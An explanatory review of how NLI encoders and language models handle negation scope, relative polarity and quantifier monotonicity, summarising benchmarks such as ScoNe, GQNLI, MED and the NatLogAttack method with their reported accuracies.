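The evidence and the claim can each appear with or without "not", which gives four cases. The claim is true if the two sentences agree and false if they disagree, so a second negation restores the original label. A model that ignores "not" gets two of the four cases right. A model that answers "false" whenever it finds a "not" gets three right and fails only when both sentences contain one. The FEVER negation rules never altered the evidence, so they rarely produced a case with "not" in both.

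The table holds only if both sentences describe the same event. If the premise is about a different gate, the answer is "neutral" in all four cases.

### What the "not" applies to

The scope of a negation is the part of the sentence it applies to. A premise can contain "not" without denying the event in the claim, and it can deny the event without using any negation word. The invented premises below are each paired with the claim "The gallery opened."

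| Premise | Correct label | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| The gallery did not open. | contradiction | "not" applies to the opening |
| The gallery, which did not charge for entry, opened. | entailment | "not" applies only to the charging |
| The gallery opened, but not on time. | entailment | "not" applies only to the timing |
| It is not true that the gallery did not open. | entailment | the two negations cancel out |
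| The gallery failed to open. | contradiction | "failed to" denies what follows it |

"Failed to" works as a negation because someone who fails to do a thing doesn't do it. The phrase also suggests that somebody tried to do it or expected it to happen, so it means slightly more than "did not". A model that checks only for "not", "no" and "never" will miss it.

Word order also matters when a negated sentence has a quantifier. "Not all the galleries opened" means only that at least one did not open, while "All the galleries did not open" is ambiguous and can mean either that or that none opened.

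### Adding "not" to benchmark sentences

The standard benchmarks do little to make models learn any of this. In *An Analysis of Natural Language Inference Benchmarks through the Lens of Negation*, Hossain, Kovatchev and colleagues (2020) ran a negation detector over several large collections of English text. It found a negation in 8.69% of Wikipedia sentences and in 17 to 30% of sentences from books, reviews, conversations and other sources. MultiNLI is within that range at 22.63%, but the figure is only 7.16% for RTE (Recognizing Textual Entailment), an older and smaller collection with two labels, and 1.19% for SNLI, since captions rarely mention what a photo doesn't show.

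Many of the negations that do occur are irrelevant to the label. The researchers examined 100 pairs with a negation from each benchmark and found that removing it would not change the correct answer in 76% of the RTE pairs, 48% of the SNLI pairs and 52% of the MultiNLI pairs. For example, one SNLI premise describes a shirtless man performing with a baton, which entails that he is doing something with a baton whether or not he is wearing a shirt. A model can therefore do well on these pairs without understanding negation. RoBERTa scored 88.0% on the MultiNLI development pairs that contain a negation and 87.9% on the whole development set.

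To create pairs in which negation affects the correct label, Hossain and colleagues took 500 pairs from each benchmark and added "not" to the main verb of the premise, the hypothesis or both, which gave 4,500 new pairs. People labelled every new pair because the original label doesn't determine the new ones.

| Original premise and hypothesis | Neither negated | Premise negated | Hypothesis negated | Both negated |
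|---|---|---|---|---|
| The lot upon which it is built had been vacant. / The lot had been vacant. | entailment | contradiction | contradiction | entailment |
| Two people are working on computers. / Two people are near the computers. | entailment | neutral | contradiction | neutral |
| Young man walking dog. / The man is walking his cat. | contradiction | neutral | entailment | neutral |

Only the vacant lot example follows the four-way table, because its premise and hypothesis make nearly the same statement. People who are not working on computers may still be near them, so negating that premise does not determine whether the hypothesis is true.

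Even negating the hypothesis changed labels less predictably than it should in theory. It should swap entailment and contradiction, leaving each at about a third of the new pairs, as in the original data. Annotators labelled 47.6% of the MultiNLI pairs with a negated hypothesis as contradictions and only 24.0% as entailments. Allowing for some chance variation in the sample, at least one pair in seven must have departed from the rule. An attacker who derived the labels automatically would have counted some of a model's reasonable answers as errors.

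Hossain and colleagues tested three fine-tuned encoders (RoBERTa, BERT and XLNet). The table shows RoBERTa's accuracy in percent. For the last column, they added 70% of the new pairs to the ordinary training data and tested on the other 30%.

| Source of the pairs | Ordinary pairs | New pairs | Always choosing the commonest label on the new pairs | Held-out new pairs, before → after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
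| RTE | 75.8 | 62.5 | 78.9 | 64.4 → 88.2 |
| SNLI | 91.6 | 51.9 | 56.5 | 52.0 → 75.3 |
| MultiNLI | 87.9 | 66.7 | 39.3 | 64.0 → 67.3 |

The encoders' scores on RTE pairs with a negated hypothesis suggest that they often failed to account for "not". The correct label for 91% of these pairs is "no entailment", so a model that chose that label whenever the hypothesis contained "not" would have scored about 91%. RoBERTa scored 51.4%, XLNet 44.2% and BERT 39.2%. A model that repeated its answers to the original pairs would score roughly 45% if the original labels and its errors were both evenly split between the two classes.

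Training on the new pairs helped a lot on RTE and SNLI, though some of the RTE gain may come from learning that "no entailment" is the usual answer. On MultiNLI, the three models gained only about three to six points. Hossain and colleagues concluded that encoders may be unable to learn the intricacies of negation in such varied text. But MultiNLI already has hundreds of thousands of pairs, so the roughly 1,050 new ones may have been too few to change the models' predictions much.

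### Two tests of scope

Hossain and colleagues always added "not" to the main verb, so their pairs don't show whether a model can recognise a negation that leaves the main statement intact. *ScoNe* (She, Bowman and colleagues, 2023) tests this with 1,202 sets of six sentence pairs. The two sentences in each pair differ by one noun, such as "horse" and "racehorse", and the six pairs in each set have zero, one or two negations in different places.

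Falling off a horse doesn't entail falling off a racehorse, but not falling off a horse does entail not falling off a racehorse. Negating the fall therefore changes the label (an example of monotonicity), and negating it a second time changes the label back. A negation elsewhere in the sentence doesn't change the label.

The table gives a shortened premise for each version. The hypothesis is the same sentence with "racehorse". Accuracy is in percent. The first DeBERTa column is for an encoder trained on MultiNLI, FEVER claims and a third NLI dataset.

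| Premise | Correct label | DeBERTa | DeBERTa, also trained on Hossain's pairs | DeBERTa, also trained on single negations | InstructGPT, best prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The cowboy fell off a horse. | neutral | 82.0 | 91.3 | 96.2 | 99 |
| The cowboy did not fear anything, until he fell off a horse. | neutral | 86.0 | 88.5 | 87.5 | 97 |
| The cowboy, who was not old, was not proud that he fell off a horse. | neutral | 81.5 | 83.0 | 99.5 | 98 |
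| There is no way that the cowboy did not fall off a horse. | neutral | 91.0 | 70.4 | 8.9 | 89 |
| The cowboy did not fall off a horse. | entailment | 5.0 | 37.0 | 100.0 | 69 |
| The cowboy did not fall off a horse, but the competition was not important. | entailment | 5.0 | 29.0 | 100.0 | 43 |

A model that ignored every negation would score 100% in the first four rows, 0% in the last two and about 67% overall. DeBERTa's scores come close to that pattern. InstructGPT, an OpenAI language model from before ChatGPT, scored 82% overall, but its errors were concentrated in the same two rows.

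Training DeBERTa on pairs in which one negation reverses the inference fixed its errors on those rows but made it fail on another. It then usually reversed its answer when a negation applied to the fall, even if a second negation cancelled the first. It had evidently learned where a negation must appear to affect the answer, but not that two cancel out. After training on ScoNe's own examples as well, it scored 100% on all six versions in a test that used different nouns. An encoder can therefore learn these sentence forms from enough examples, which weakens the argument that it cannot learn negation.

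She et al. also gave InstructGPT short stories to finish. In one, Glen either is or is not a fan of learning math and then discovers that calculus is compulsory. The model's endings fitted the negation in 92% of cases without examples and 95% with them. Part of its trouble with ScoNe therefore came from the form of the question, although the negations in the stories were also simpler.

*NaN-NLI* is a smaller test with less regular sentences. In *Not another Negation Benchmark*, Truong, Cohn and colleagues (2022) took 48 premises from a reference grammar of English and wrote 258 hypotheses with as few changes as possible. For instance, "She didn't promise to help him" contradicts "She promised to help him" but is neutral towards "She promised not to help him", where "not" negates the helping rather than the promising.

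A RoBERTa model trained on MultiNLI and Hossain's pairs labelled every hypothesis correctly for only 14 of the 48 premises. It made no errors on sentences such as "They are leaving not on Friday but on Saturday", where "not" rejects one of two stated options. Its error rate was 56% when "not" appeared with a quantifier. Given "Not one, not two, but three of them made the mistake", it accepted the hypothesis that more than three made the mistake. The error rates for individual constructions are rough because there were so few premises.

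Small language models still struggle with ScoNe. *Not all Negation Cues are Equal* (Tan and Blanco, 2026) reports scores of 49.2% for a one-billion-parameter Llama model and 53.4% for a three-billion-parameter one, both without examples. Extra training on predicting whether the next sentence contains a negation raised the larger model's score to as much as 64.4%, still below the 67% that a model can get by ignoring negation.

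Tan and Blanco also compared kinds of negation on a reading-comprehension test. The larger Llama model answered 60.5% of questions correctly when the negation was a single word such as "not", and 56.4% when it was part of a word, as in "unable". Its accuracy was only 59.5% even on the most frequent negations, and fell to 54.6% on the rarest.

Results are also mixed when a model is asked directly for the scope of "not", meaning the words it affects, because the score depends heavily on the form of the answer. In *Revisiting the Systematicity in Negation in the Era of In-Context Learning*, Yanaka and Yamamoto (2026) showed Qwen3-4B ten worked examples without instructions. The model copied out the scope correctly in 76.0% of new sentences, but gave its last word correctly in only 32.6%. When it had to mark each position with 0 or 1, it scored zero. A model that can copy out the whole scope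 has identified its last word, so most of the gap between the first two scores must come from failing to work out the task.

### When almost any other answer would do

Larger and newer models often fail on a different kind of negated question. Yoon, Lim and colleagues (2026), in *How Do LLMs Change Predictions Under Negation?*, asked eight models questions such as "What is the capital of Spain?" and then "What is not the capital of Spain?" When a model had answered the original question correctly, it repeated that answer to the negated version 37 to 71% of the time. The rate was 71% for Llama 3.1 8B, 52% for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna, 40% for Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5 and 37% for Google's Gemma 3 27B.

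The study covers about 105,000 pairs of questions on facts, relationships between invented people, and images. The negations were "not", "n't", "never" and "by no means". When the models did change their answers, they nearly always named something of the right type, such as another city. Larger models did better within the Gemma 3 family, where the share of repeated answers fell from 61% for the smallest model to 37% for the largest. Three years earlier, *Language models are not naysayers* (2023) reported almost no benefit from size on negated NLI pairs.

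These percentages aren't comparable with error rates in NLI, where the model chooses from two or three labels and negating the claim often makes one particular other label correct. In the open question, "not" only excludes Madrid, so Paris, Lisbon and Rome are all correct. A random city is therefore much more likely to be right than a random choice among three NLI labels. Repeating an answer is always an error in Yoon and colleagues' test, but in NLI it is right when a second negation cancels the first.

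"What is not the capital of Spain?" is also a strange question. Some repeated answers may come from models treating "not" as a typing error and answering the likelier question. Yoon and colleagues had GPT-5.6 Luna check that each question was grammatical and unambiguous, but a question can be both and still be one that nobody would ask. Models repeated their original answers more often when they were more confident in them, which would fit this explanation.

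Another possible explanation, based on internal measurements, is that the model registers the negation but the original answer is still too strong. Yoon and colleagues studied one attention head, a component that passes information between words, in Gemma 3 12B. The head normally gives much of its weight to words such as "Spain" that help retrieve the answer. That weight fell from 36.3% to 8.6% when the model successfully changed its answer, but only from 38.1% to 17.2% when it repeated its answer.

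Zhou, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *How Language Models Process Negation*, found a similar conflict when six models picked the more likely of two endings for sentences such as "An animal that cannot fly is a". The models got 92 to 97% of the affirmative versions right but only 45 to 58% of the negated ones, where guessing would give 50%. Yet the negation shifted their preference towards the correct ending in more than 95% of cases. The later layers had been pushing the models back towards the familiar association, and switching off those layers' attention to earlier words raised accuracy on negated sentences to between 64 and 69%, using the best cut-off point for each model.

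Ordinary fine-tuning can hide this problem. After Yoon and colleagues trained Gemma 3 12B on alternative answers, it changed its answer to 96.8% of negated questions of the kind it had trained on, up from 58.1%. But it gave the same few answers nearly every time. When the original answer was also the replacement it gave most often, it changed that answer in 18.8% of cases, down from 34.2%. Another method, which required a larger shift when the model was more confident, raised the overall rate to 96.6% with much more varied answers.

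### Event match times relative polarity

Some models handle the four-way table almost perfectly when the sentences are simple. Doan, Hiraoka and colleagues (2026) propose in *Polarity Composition Hypothesis* that these models combine two pieces of information: whether the premise and claim describe the same event, and whether they agree in polarity, meaning both affirm the event or both deny it.

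In the notation of the hypothesis, an affirmative sentence has polarity *p* = +1 and a negated one has *p* = −1. For premise *i* and claim *c*, the relative polarity is

*ρ*ᵢ = *p*ᵢ × *p*_c,

which is +1 if they agree and −1 if they disagree. The match *m*ᵢ is 1 if the subject, verb and object are all the same, and 0 otherwise. The result is

*r*ᵢ = *m*ᵢ × *ρ*ᵢ,

where +1 means "true", −1 means "false" and 0 means "unknown". With several premises, the model adds the results, on the assumption that at most one premise matches.

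| Premise | Claim | *m* | *ρ* | *m* × *ρ* | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| John did not visit PlaceA. | John did not visit PlaceA. | 1 | (−1) × (−1) = +1 | +1 | true |
| John did not visit PlaceA. | John visited PlaceA. | 1 | (−1) × (+1) = −1 | −1 | false |
| John did not visit PlaceA. | John visited PlaceB. | 0 | (−1) × (+1) = −1 | 0 | unknown |

Doan and colleagues tested seven models with about 4 to 12 billion parameters. Each prompt ended with "Answer:", and they recorded which of the letters T, F and U the model gave the highest probability of coming next. The polarity test used matching events, and the mismatch test changed one or more parts of the event. The selection test mixed one matching premise with two irrelevant ones. Accuracy is in percent.

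| Model | Polarity | Mismatch | Selection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 100.0 | 98.9 | 98.9 |
| Phi-4 Mini | 93.3 | 98.9 | 89.4 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 99.7 | 94.8 | 98.1 |
| OLMo 3 7B | 90.1 | 57.4 | 91.6 |
| Granite 4.1 8B | 95.9 | 51.7 | 71.6 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 50.1 | 0.1 | 50.0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 51.9 | 0.1 | 50.0 |

Only Qwen3-8B, Phi-4 Mini and Gemma 3 12B passed all three tests. The other four scored below 60% on mismatched events. Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1 answered "true" to nearly everything, which is right for half of the polarity test and always wrong for mismatches. They may have had trouble with the three-letter format rather than the negation, since the researchers didn't let any model write out an answer. OLMo and Granite did well with matching events, so their main weakness was failing to recognise that a premise about a different event leaves the claim open.

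Qwen3-8B correctly answered "true" when both sentences were negative, so it can't have reached these scores by treating "not" as a cue for "false". Adding or removing "not" in the matching premise shifted the model's preference between T and F 37 times as much as doing so in an irrelevant premise.

### Swapping part of a hidden state

Correct answers alone don't show that a model computes match and relative polarity separately. Doan and colleagues therefore altered the internal calculations of Qwen3-8B and Phi-4 Mini. As a model processes text, each layer represents each word or word fragment as a long list of numbers, its hidden state. If part of that list carries the relative polarity, replacing only that part should change the answer in a predictable way:

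1. Run the model on a base prompt in which the premise and claim agree, so the answer is "true".
2. Run it on a source prompt in which they disagree, and save its hidden state at the same layer and position.
3. Replace the part of the base state thought to carry relative polarity with the same part of the source state, and leave the rest alone.
4. Let the model finish. The words of the base prompt still call for "true", but the answer should now be "false".

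The part is a set of 64 directions in the space of possible hidden states, and usually not 64 separate numbers on the list. A search procedure finds these directions by training on example swaps while the model itself stays fixed. If the columns of the matrix *B* are the directions, and *h*_b and *h*_s are the base and source states, the new state is

*h*_new = *h*_b + *B B*ᵀ(*h*_s − *h*_b).

A flipped answer isn't enough evidence that the swapped part carries whether the two sentences' polarities agree, since it might carry the polarity of just one sentence. The researchers therefore also used source prompts in which both polarities differed from the base prompt. Both polarities then change, but whether they agree doesn't, so the answer should stay the same. Each score in the table is the lowest percentage of correct outcomes on any of the main checks for that quantity.

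| Swapped quantity | End of claim, Phi-4 Mini | End of claim, Qwen3-8B | Before the answer, Phi-4 Mini | Before the answer, Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Polarity of the premise | 68.3 | 70.2 | 41.7 | 15.3 |
| Polarity of the claim | 77.0 | 88.1 | 52.4 | 13.3 |
| Relative polarity | 99.8 | 99.9 | 99.4 | 99.3 |
| Event match | 88.4 | 90.7 | 68.9 | 62.9 |

Each sentence's polarity is easiest to find at the end of the claim and much harder to find just before the answer, while their relative polarity remains easy to find. This is what one would expect if the model first compares the sentences and then carries the result forward.

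To test whether match and relative polarity work together, the researchers started with a base prompt that had no matching event, so its answer was "unknown". They then swapped in the match from one source prompt and the relative polarity from another. Qwen3-8B gave the predicted answer in 92.3% of cases where that answer was "false" and 98.5% where it was "true". Swapping only one of the two succeeded in less than 3% of cases.

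The swapped part may not be relative polarity, however. For matching events, "the sentences agree" always means that the answer is "true", so the part could instead carry the decision between "true" and "false". Doan and colleagues acknowledge this. They also took the part from prompts with mismatched events and put it into prompts with matching ones. When the relative polarity was the same in both, the answer should have stayed the same, but it did so in at most 13.5% of cases. The part therefore doesn't have one fixed meaning in all prompts. The swaps are good evidence that matching and the true-or-false decision are separate and interact, but weaker evidence that the models literally multiply two polarities.

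### From templates to ordinary sentences

The results carry over well to other ways of denying the same simple event. Doan and colleagues replaced "did not" with "didn't", "never", "did not ever", "failed to" and "it is not the case that". Qwen3-8B scored 99.8% on every form. Phi-4 Mini ranged from 85.2% for "didn't" to 98.5% for "did not ever", with 86.5% for "failed to". The search had used only "did not" to find the directions for relative polarity, but they worked for all the other forms in at least 98% of swaps. Since "failed to" contains no negation word, the directions must represent more than the presence of "not".

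Ordinary sentences were harder. The researchers used 155 sets of four MultiNLI pairs whose labels follow the four-way table. Qwen3-8B labelled 80.2% of the pairs correctly and got all four right in 54.8% of the sets. For Phi-4 Mini, the figures were 54.8% and 18.1%. These sets leave out cases like the people at the computers, where negating the premise makes the pair neutral, so a full sample might well be harder.

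Swapping relative polarity just before the answer still reversed the preference between "true" and "false" in 91.4% of cases for Qwen3-8B and 84.6% for Phi-4 Mini. Changing the match to turn an "unknown" answer into "true" or "false" worked in only about 65% of cases. Doan and colleagues suggest that the bottleneck may be recognising that two statements describe the same event. This is plausible because the matching words are identical in the templates, while in MultiNLI a model may have to connect "agreed" with "encouraged" before polarity matters.

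Gemma 3 12B scored at least 94.8% on each of Doan and colleagues' tests, yet it repeated its original answer to 53% of Yoon and colleagues' negated questions. It can evidently compare a negated sentence with a claim when it is given both and a list of possible answers, but a strong association may still outweigh the "not" when it has to produce an answer itself. Llama 3.1 8B did badly on both tests, so the difference between tasks doesn't account for every failure.

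Wording can affect accuracy even on yes-or-no questions. Hasan, Greff and Grissom (2026), in *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators*, tested 29 models on inferences such as whether someone who will probably be at a party might be there. Replacing "Is it incorrect that" with "Is it not correct that" changed a model's accuracy by up to 64 points. Some of that gap may reflect normal usage, since people often ask "Is it not correct that" when they expect the answer "yes". But most of the models also favoured either "yes" or "no" regardless of the inference, even on questions without negation. Only nine models beat chance both on questions whose correct answer was "yes" and on those whose correct answer was "no".

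The polarity hypothesis covers only negations of a single, named event. If the premise is "No one visited PlaceA" and the claim is "John visited PlaceA", the subjects differ, so *m* is 0 and the formula gives "unknown". The correct answer is "false", because "no one" includes John.

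## Replaced quantifiers: all, most, some, no

The quantifiers "all", "most", "some" and "no" each express a relation between two sets. For example, "No one visited PlaceA" means that the set of people and the set of visitors to PlaceA have no members in common. Logicians worked out the general theory in the 1950s and 1960s, and Barwise and Cooper pioneered its use for natural language in 1981, as *Cognitive Thermometers* (2026) notes.

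In "All the museum's galleries opened in 2001", let *A* be the set of galleries and *B* the set of things that opened in 2001. *A* \ *B* is the set of galleries that didn't open in 2001, and *n* counts the members of a set.

| Sentence | Condition | In words |
|---|---|---|
| All *A* are *B* | *A* ⊆ *B* | *A* lies entirely within *B* |
| Most *A* are *B* | *n*(*A* ∩ *B*) > *n*(*A* \ *B*) | more than half of *A* is in *B* |
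| Some *A* are *B* | *A* ∩ *B* ≠ ∅ | the sets overlap |
| No *A* are *B* | *A* ∩ *B* = ∅ | the sets don't overlap |

These conditions determine which swaps preserve the truth of a sentence. The table assumes that the original is true and that *A* is not empty. "Open" means that the new sentence could be true or false.

| True original | Changed to "all" | Changed to "most" | Changed to "some" | Changed to "no" |
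|---|---|---|---|---|
| All *A* are *B* | | true | true | false |
| Most *A* are *B* | open | | true | false |
| Some *A* are *B* | open | open | | false |
| No *A* are *B* | false | false | false | |

If the museum had no galleries, the "all" and "no" versions would both be true in logic, while the "some" and "most" versions would be false. Inferring "some" from "all" therefore assumes that there is at least one gallery. Ordinary claims about named things nearly always meet this kind of assumption.

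An attacker can infer less from a false original than from a true one. If "all" is false, the versions with "most", "some" and "no" could each be true or false. If "some" is false, "no" must be true, and "all" and "most" must be false. These questions didn't arise for the FEVER rules because the only quantifier they added was "there exists".

### Replacing the words around a quantifier

An attacker can also leave the quantifier alone and replace a noun or verb near it with a more general or more specific one. Whether the new sentence still follows depends on the monotonicity of that position. Choi (2026), in *How Much Human Label Variation Does Formal Semantic Structure Explain?*, illustrates this with dogs:

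- "Some dogs bark" entails "Some animals bark". Every dog is an animal, so a dog that barks is also an animal that barks. The position is upward monotone, which means that a more general term is safe.
- "No dogs bark" entails "No puppies bark". If the set of dogs doesn't overlap with the set of things that bark, no part of it does either. The position is downward monotone, which means that a more specific term is safe.

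A quantifier can have different directions for its noun and for the rest of the sentence. Yanaka, Mineshima and colleagues (2019), in *Can neural networks understand monotonicity reasoning?*, list the directions for common quantifiers, including these:

| Quantifier | Noun after it | Rest of the sentence |
|---|---|---|
| some, a few, many | upward | upward |
| all, every | downward | upward |
| no, few | downward | downward |
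| most | neither | upward |
| exactly three | neither | neither |

Replacing the noun after "most" with a narrower or broader one can make a true sentence false. If three of four dogs bark, "Most dogs bark" is true, but "Most puppies bark" is false if the silent dog is the only puppy, and "Most animals bark" is false if there are also ten silent cats.

Negation reverses the direction of entailment. "All workers joined for a dinner" entails "All new workers joined for a dinner", so if the second sentence is false, the first must be false too. "Not all new workers joined" therefore entails "Not all workers joined", and it is now safe to replace a term with a more general one. A second reversal restores the original direction.

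### GQNLI, a test built around quantifiers

Cui, Hershcovich and Søgaard (2022), in *Generalized Quantifiers as a Source of Error in Multilingual NLU Benchmarks*, searched for 11 kinds of quantifier in NLI hypotheses. They found at least one in 13.2% of SNLI's test hypotheses and in just under 8% of MultiNLI's development hypotheses. Most of the quantifiers in SNLI were plain numbers, as in "two dogs". The word "most" occurred once in SNLI and 74 times in MultiNLI. They counted "many" and "several" as "some". None of the 11 kinds covers "no", so the true share of hypotheses with a quantifier is probably higher.

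Across SNLI, MultiNLI and the harder dataset ANLI, RoBERTa scored only slightly lower on hypotheses with a quantifier (85.5%) than it did overall (87.3%). Its scores were lower for "most" (80.9%) and "few" (78.3%). These figures may overstate how well the model handles quantifiers, because benchmark pairs don't always require reasoning about the quantity. For instance, when a hypothesis contained a percentage, the premise usually contained the same one.

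Cui and colleagues therefore built GQNLI, a harder test with 300 pairs:

1. They chose ten premises from SNLI and ANLI that suited the addition of quantifiers.
2. They wrote simple hypotheses and kept those that a RoBERTa model trained on MultiNLI got wrong or was unsure about, which gave 100 pairs.
3. Two of the researchers labelled the pairs and agreed closely.
4. They tripled the set by changing other words, such as "dogs" to "cats", without changing the labels.

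One premise describes six dogs, of which three brown ones, a black one and a white one are running on the grass. The sixth dog is not mentioned, so the hypothesis "Some dogs sit" is neutral. A model can reach this label only by adding up the groups and comparing the total with six.

The table shows accuracy for the best model and the average of all 11 models tested. Guessing would score about 33%.

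| Quantifier | Occurrences | Best model (%) | Average of 11 models (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| some | 27 | 81.5 | 58 |
| most | 18 | 66.7 | 51 |
| a fraction, such as two thirds | 24 | 50.0 | 47 |
| more than *k* | 51 | 49.0 | 42 |
| all | 51 | 54.9 | 41 |
| few | 9 | 55.6 | 38 |
| exactly *k* | 170 | 44.7 | 37 |
| each other | 36 | 44.4 | 36 |
| a percentage | 45 | 48.9 | 33 |
| less than *k* | 33 | 33.3 | 33 |
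| between two numbers | 21 | 28.6 | 24 |

The best model, a DeBERTa encoder trained on MultiNLI, FEVER claims and ANLI, scored 48.0% overall. RoBERTa trained on MultiNLI alone scored 28.2%, but that score is not very informative because the test pairs were chosen because that kind of model struggled with them. The test is fairer to the other models, although they were trained on much of the same data and may share some of RoBERTa's weaknesses.

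Cui and colleagues conclude that "some" and "all" are generally easier than proportional quantifiers such as "most". That holds for "some", but the models did better on "most" than on "all". Cui and colleagues also call negation particularly difficult, yet ten of the 11 models scored higher on hypotheses with a negation than on the whole test. With only 100 original pairs, and probably three for "few", the order of the rows is uncertain, but the low overall scores are much better established.

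The models had clearer difficulty comparing groups with their parts, as in the example of the six dogs. The best model scored 44.4% on pairs that required this comparison and 54.1% on the rest. RoBERTa with the larger training set scored 27.5% and 59.5%.

Some correct answers also depended on irrelevant words. In one pair, two thirds of six children wear red tops and the rest wear green. A DeBERTa model correctly labelled this as contradicting the claim that 80 to 90% of them don't wear red, but it failed when the colours were changed to beige and cyan. A model that based its answer on the proportions would have given the same answer both times.

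### Training in one direction harms the other

Yanaka and colleagues tested monotonicity directly with MED, the Monotonicity Entailment Dataset. It has 5,382 sentence pairs, each labelled entailment or non-entailment. About three-quarters came from paid workers, who replaced part of a sentence with something more specific, and the rest came from linguistics papers and older test sets.

BERT trained on MultiNLI scored 82.7% on upward inferences but only 22.8% on downward ones. Random guessing would score about 50% on the downward pairs, so the model's errors must have been systematic. One likely error was to treat a sentence as entailing its shorter versions but not its longer ones. This usually works in upward positions, because removing details makes a description more general, but fails in downward ones.

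Pairs with "or" separate the effect of sentence length from the effect of inference direction. "Every man sang" entails "Every man sang or danced", an upward inference that makes the sentence longer. BERT scored 4.2% on upward pairs with "or". "Not many campers have had a sunburn or caught a cold" entails "Not many campers have caught a cold", a downward inference that makes the sentence shorter. BERT scored 80.4% on downward pairs with "or". Its accuracy evidently depended more on sentence length than on the direction of the inference. This shortcut is similar to the subsequence heuristic in HANS.

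Yanaka and colleagues found only 77 examples of downward inference in MultiNLI's training set of nearly 400,000 pairs. They then added HELP, an automatically generated collection of 21,192 downward and 7,784 upward examples.

| Type of pair | Trained on MultiNLI (%) | Trained on MultiNLI and HELP (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Upward | 82.7 | 76.0 |
| Downward | 22.8 | 70.3 |
| Neither direction | 52.7 | 59.9 |
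| Upward after two reversals | 74.2 | 28.7 |
| Upward with "or" | 4.2 | 32.3 |
| Downward with "or" | 80.4 | 40.6 |

The extra training produced a large gain on downward pairs and a smaller loss on upward ones. The loss was severe on pairs with two reversals, such as "Every cook who is not a tall man ran", which entails "Every cook who is not a man ran". Like DeBERTa on ScoNe, BERT seems to have learned that certain words reverse the answer, but not how to combine two reversals.

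The trade-off was stronger without MultiNLI. Training BERT only on upward examples from HELP raised its upward accuracy and lowered its downward accuracy, and training it only on downward examples had the opposite effect. In mixed sets of 5,000 examples, accuracy was higher in whichever direction made up more than half the examples. A model that had learned to work out the direction from the sentence should have improved in both directions.

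BERT also treated "few" and "a few" alike, although "few" is downward monotone and "a few" is upward. Its answers stayed the same when Yanaka and colleagues changed one to the other in downward pairs that every model had got wrong, and also when "few" was absent.

### NatLogAttack: many edits from one set of rules

*NatLogAttack* (Zheng and Zhu, 2023) presents a general method for attacking NLI models based on monotonicity. It uses natural logic, which derives inferences from the wording of sentences without translating them into formulas. A parser marks the monotonicity of each position in a sentence, and WordNet supplies synonyms and more general or more specific words.

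Zheng and Zhu illustrate the logic with "All the kids run", where "kids" is in a downward position and "run" is in an upward one. The table uses that sentence as the premise and adds further edits made by the same rules.

| Hypothesis | Edit | Correct label |
|---|---|---|
| All the boys run. | more specific word in a downward position | entailment |
| All the people run. | more general word in a downward position | neutral |
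| All the kids move. | more general word in an upward position | entailment |
| All the kids run quickly. | more specific phrase in an upward position | neutral |
| All the kids sleep. | word that excludes the original | contradiction |
| Not all the kids run. | negation of the whole sentence | contradiction |

The program can combine edits. "All the kids run" entails "All the boys run", which contradicts "All the boys sleep", so the first sentence also contradicts the third. This again assumes that the group includes at least one boy, because otherwise both statements about boys would be true.

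NatLogAttack edits a hypothesis that the target model has already labelled correctly. A language model ranks the new sentences by fluency, and the program tries up to 100 of them on the target. If none causes an error, it continues from the one on which the target was least confident, with a limit of 500 attempts. Each edit follows a fixed rule, but the target's outputs guide the search, so the attack is not a fixed template.

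The rules don't guarantee that every label is correct. For a neutral pair, the program makes the hypothesis more specific and assumes that the pair stays neutral. But if the premise is "The visitor bought no sculptures" and the hypothesis is "The visitor bought an artwork", changing "an artwork" to "a sculpture" turns the neutral pair into a contradiction. When the program adds a detail to turn an entailment into a neutral pair, the premise may already contain that detail, in which case the pair remains an entailment.

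Zheng and Zhu therefore had at least three people judge each example. An attack counted as successful only if the model was wrong and most of the judges agreed with the intended label. The table gives success rates in percent. SICK is another NLI dataset.

| Change of label | Model | SNLI | MultiNLI | MED | SICK |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | BERT | 35.7 | 39.7 | 56.9 | 43.6 |
| None | RoBERTa | 36.5 | 39.7 | 55.5 | 49.3 |
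| Entailment to contradiction | BERT | 37.9 | 33.2 | 48.7 | 31.8 |
| Entailment to neutral | RoBERTa | 56.8 | 50.7 | 52.1 | 57.4 |
| Contradiction to entailment | BERT | 33.4 | 34.2 | | 37.1 |
| Contradiction to entailment | RoBERTa | 36.4 | 35.1 | | 37.7 |

These rates combine two conditions, so an attack may have failed because the model resisted it or because people rejected the sentence. Some of the edits that people accepted were still strange. In one hypothesis, someone does not speak German "confidently at all on trampoline", which does follow from being unable to speak German at all.

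For label-preserving attacks, NatLogAttack beat the best of five other methods by 8 to 14 points on MED and SICK, but by only about 0.5 to 2 points on SNLI and MultiNLI. The other methods mostly replace words with related ones, which can easily change the correct label.

Zheng and Zhu conclude that models are more vulnerable to label-changing edits, mainly because successful attacks of this kind took about 1 to 10 attempts on average, compared with 34 to 50 for label-preserving ones. This difference is partly built into the comparison, because a model that does not respond to a label-changing edit repeats its old answer and is wrong, whereas a label-preserving edit has to push the model away from a correct answer. The success rates support the conclusion less consistently. Changing entailment to neutral worked better against RoBERTa than label-preserving edits on three of the four datasets,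 but the other label changes usually worked about as well or worse.

One published example of a successful attack also contains a mistake about "some". The premise is that many aliens drank some coke, and the edited hypothesis is that many aliens drank some alcohol. Zheng and Zhu's intended label is contradiction, but the aliens could have drunk both, so the logical label is neutral. RoBERTa answered "entailment", which is wrong under either label.

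### When "some" means "not all"

The swap from "all" to "some" runs directly into the two readings of "some", as the museum example shows.

| Evidence about the twelve galleries | "Some opened in 2001", meaning at least one | "Some opened in 2001", meaning some but not all |
|---|---|---|
| All twelve opened in 2001 | supported | refuted |
| Six opened in 2001 | supported | supported |
| None opened in 2001 | refuted | refuted |

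Changing a supported "all" claim always produces a case in the top row, where the label depends on how "some" is read. Replacing "all" with "most" causes the same difficulty. Ordinary benchmarks contain few such cases. Cui and colleagues counted only 22 pairs with a word like "all" in the premise and a word like "some" in the hypothesis. RoBERTa labelled 14 of them (64%) correctly, compared with about 84% for hypotheses with "some" in general. With only 22 pairs, we can't tell whether the reading of "some" caused the errors.

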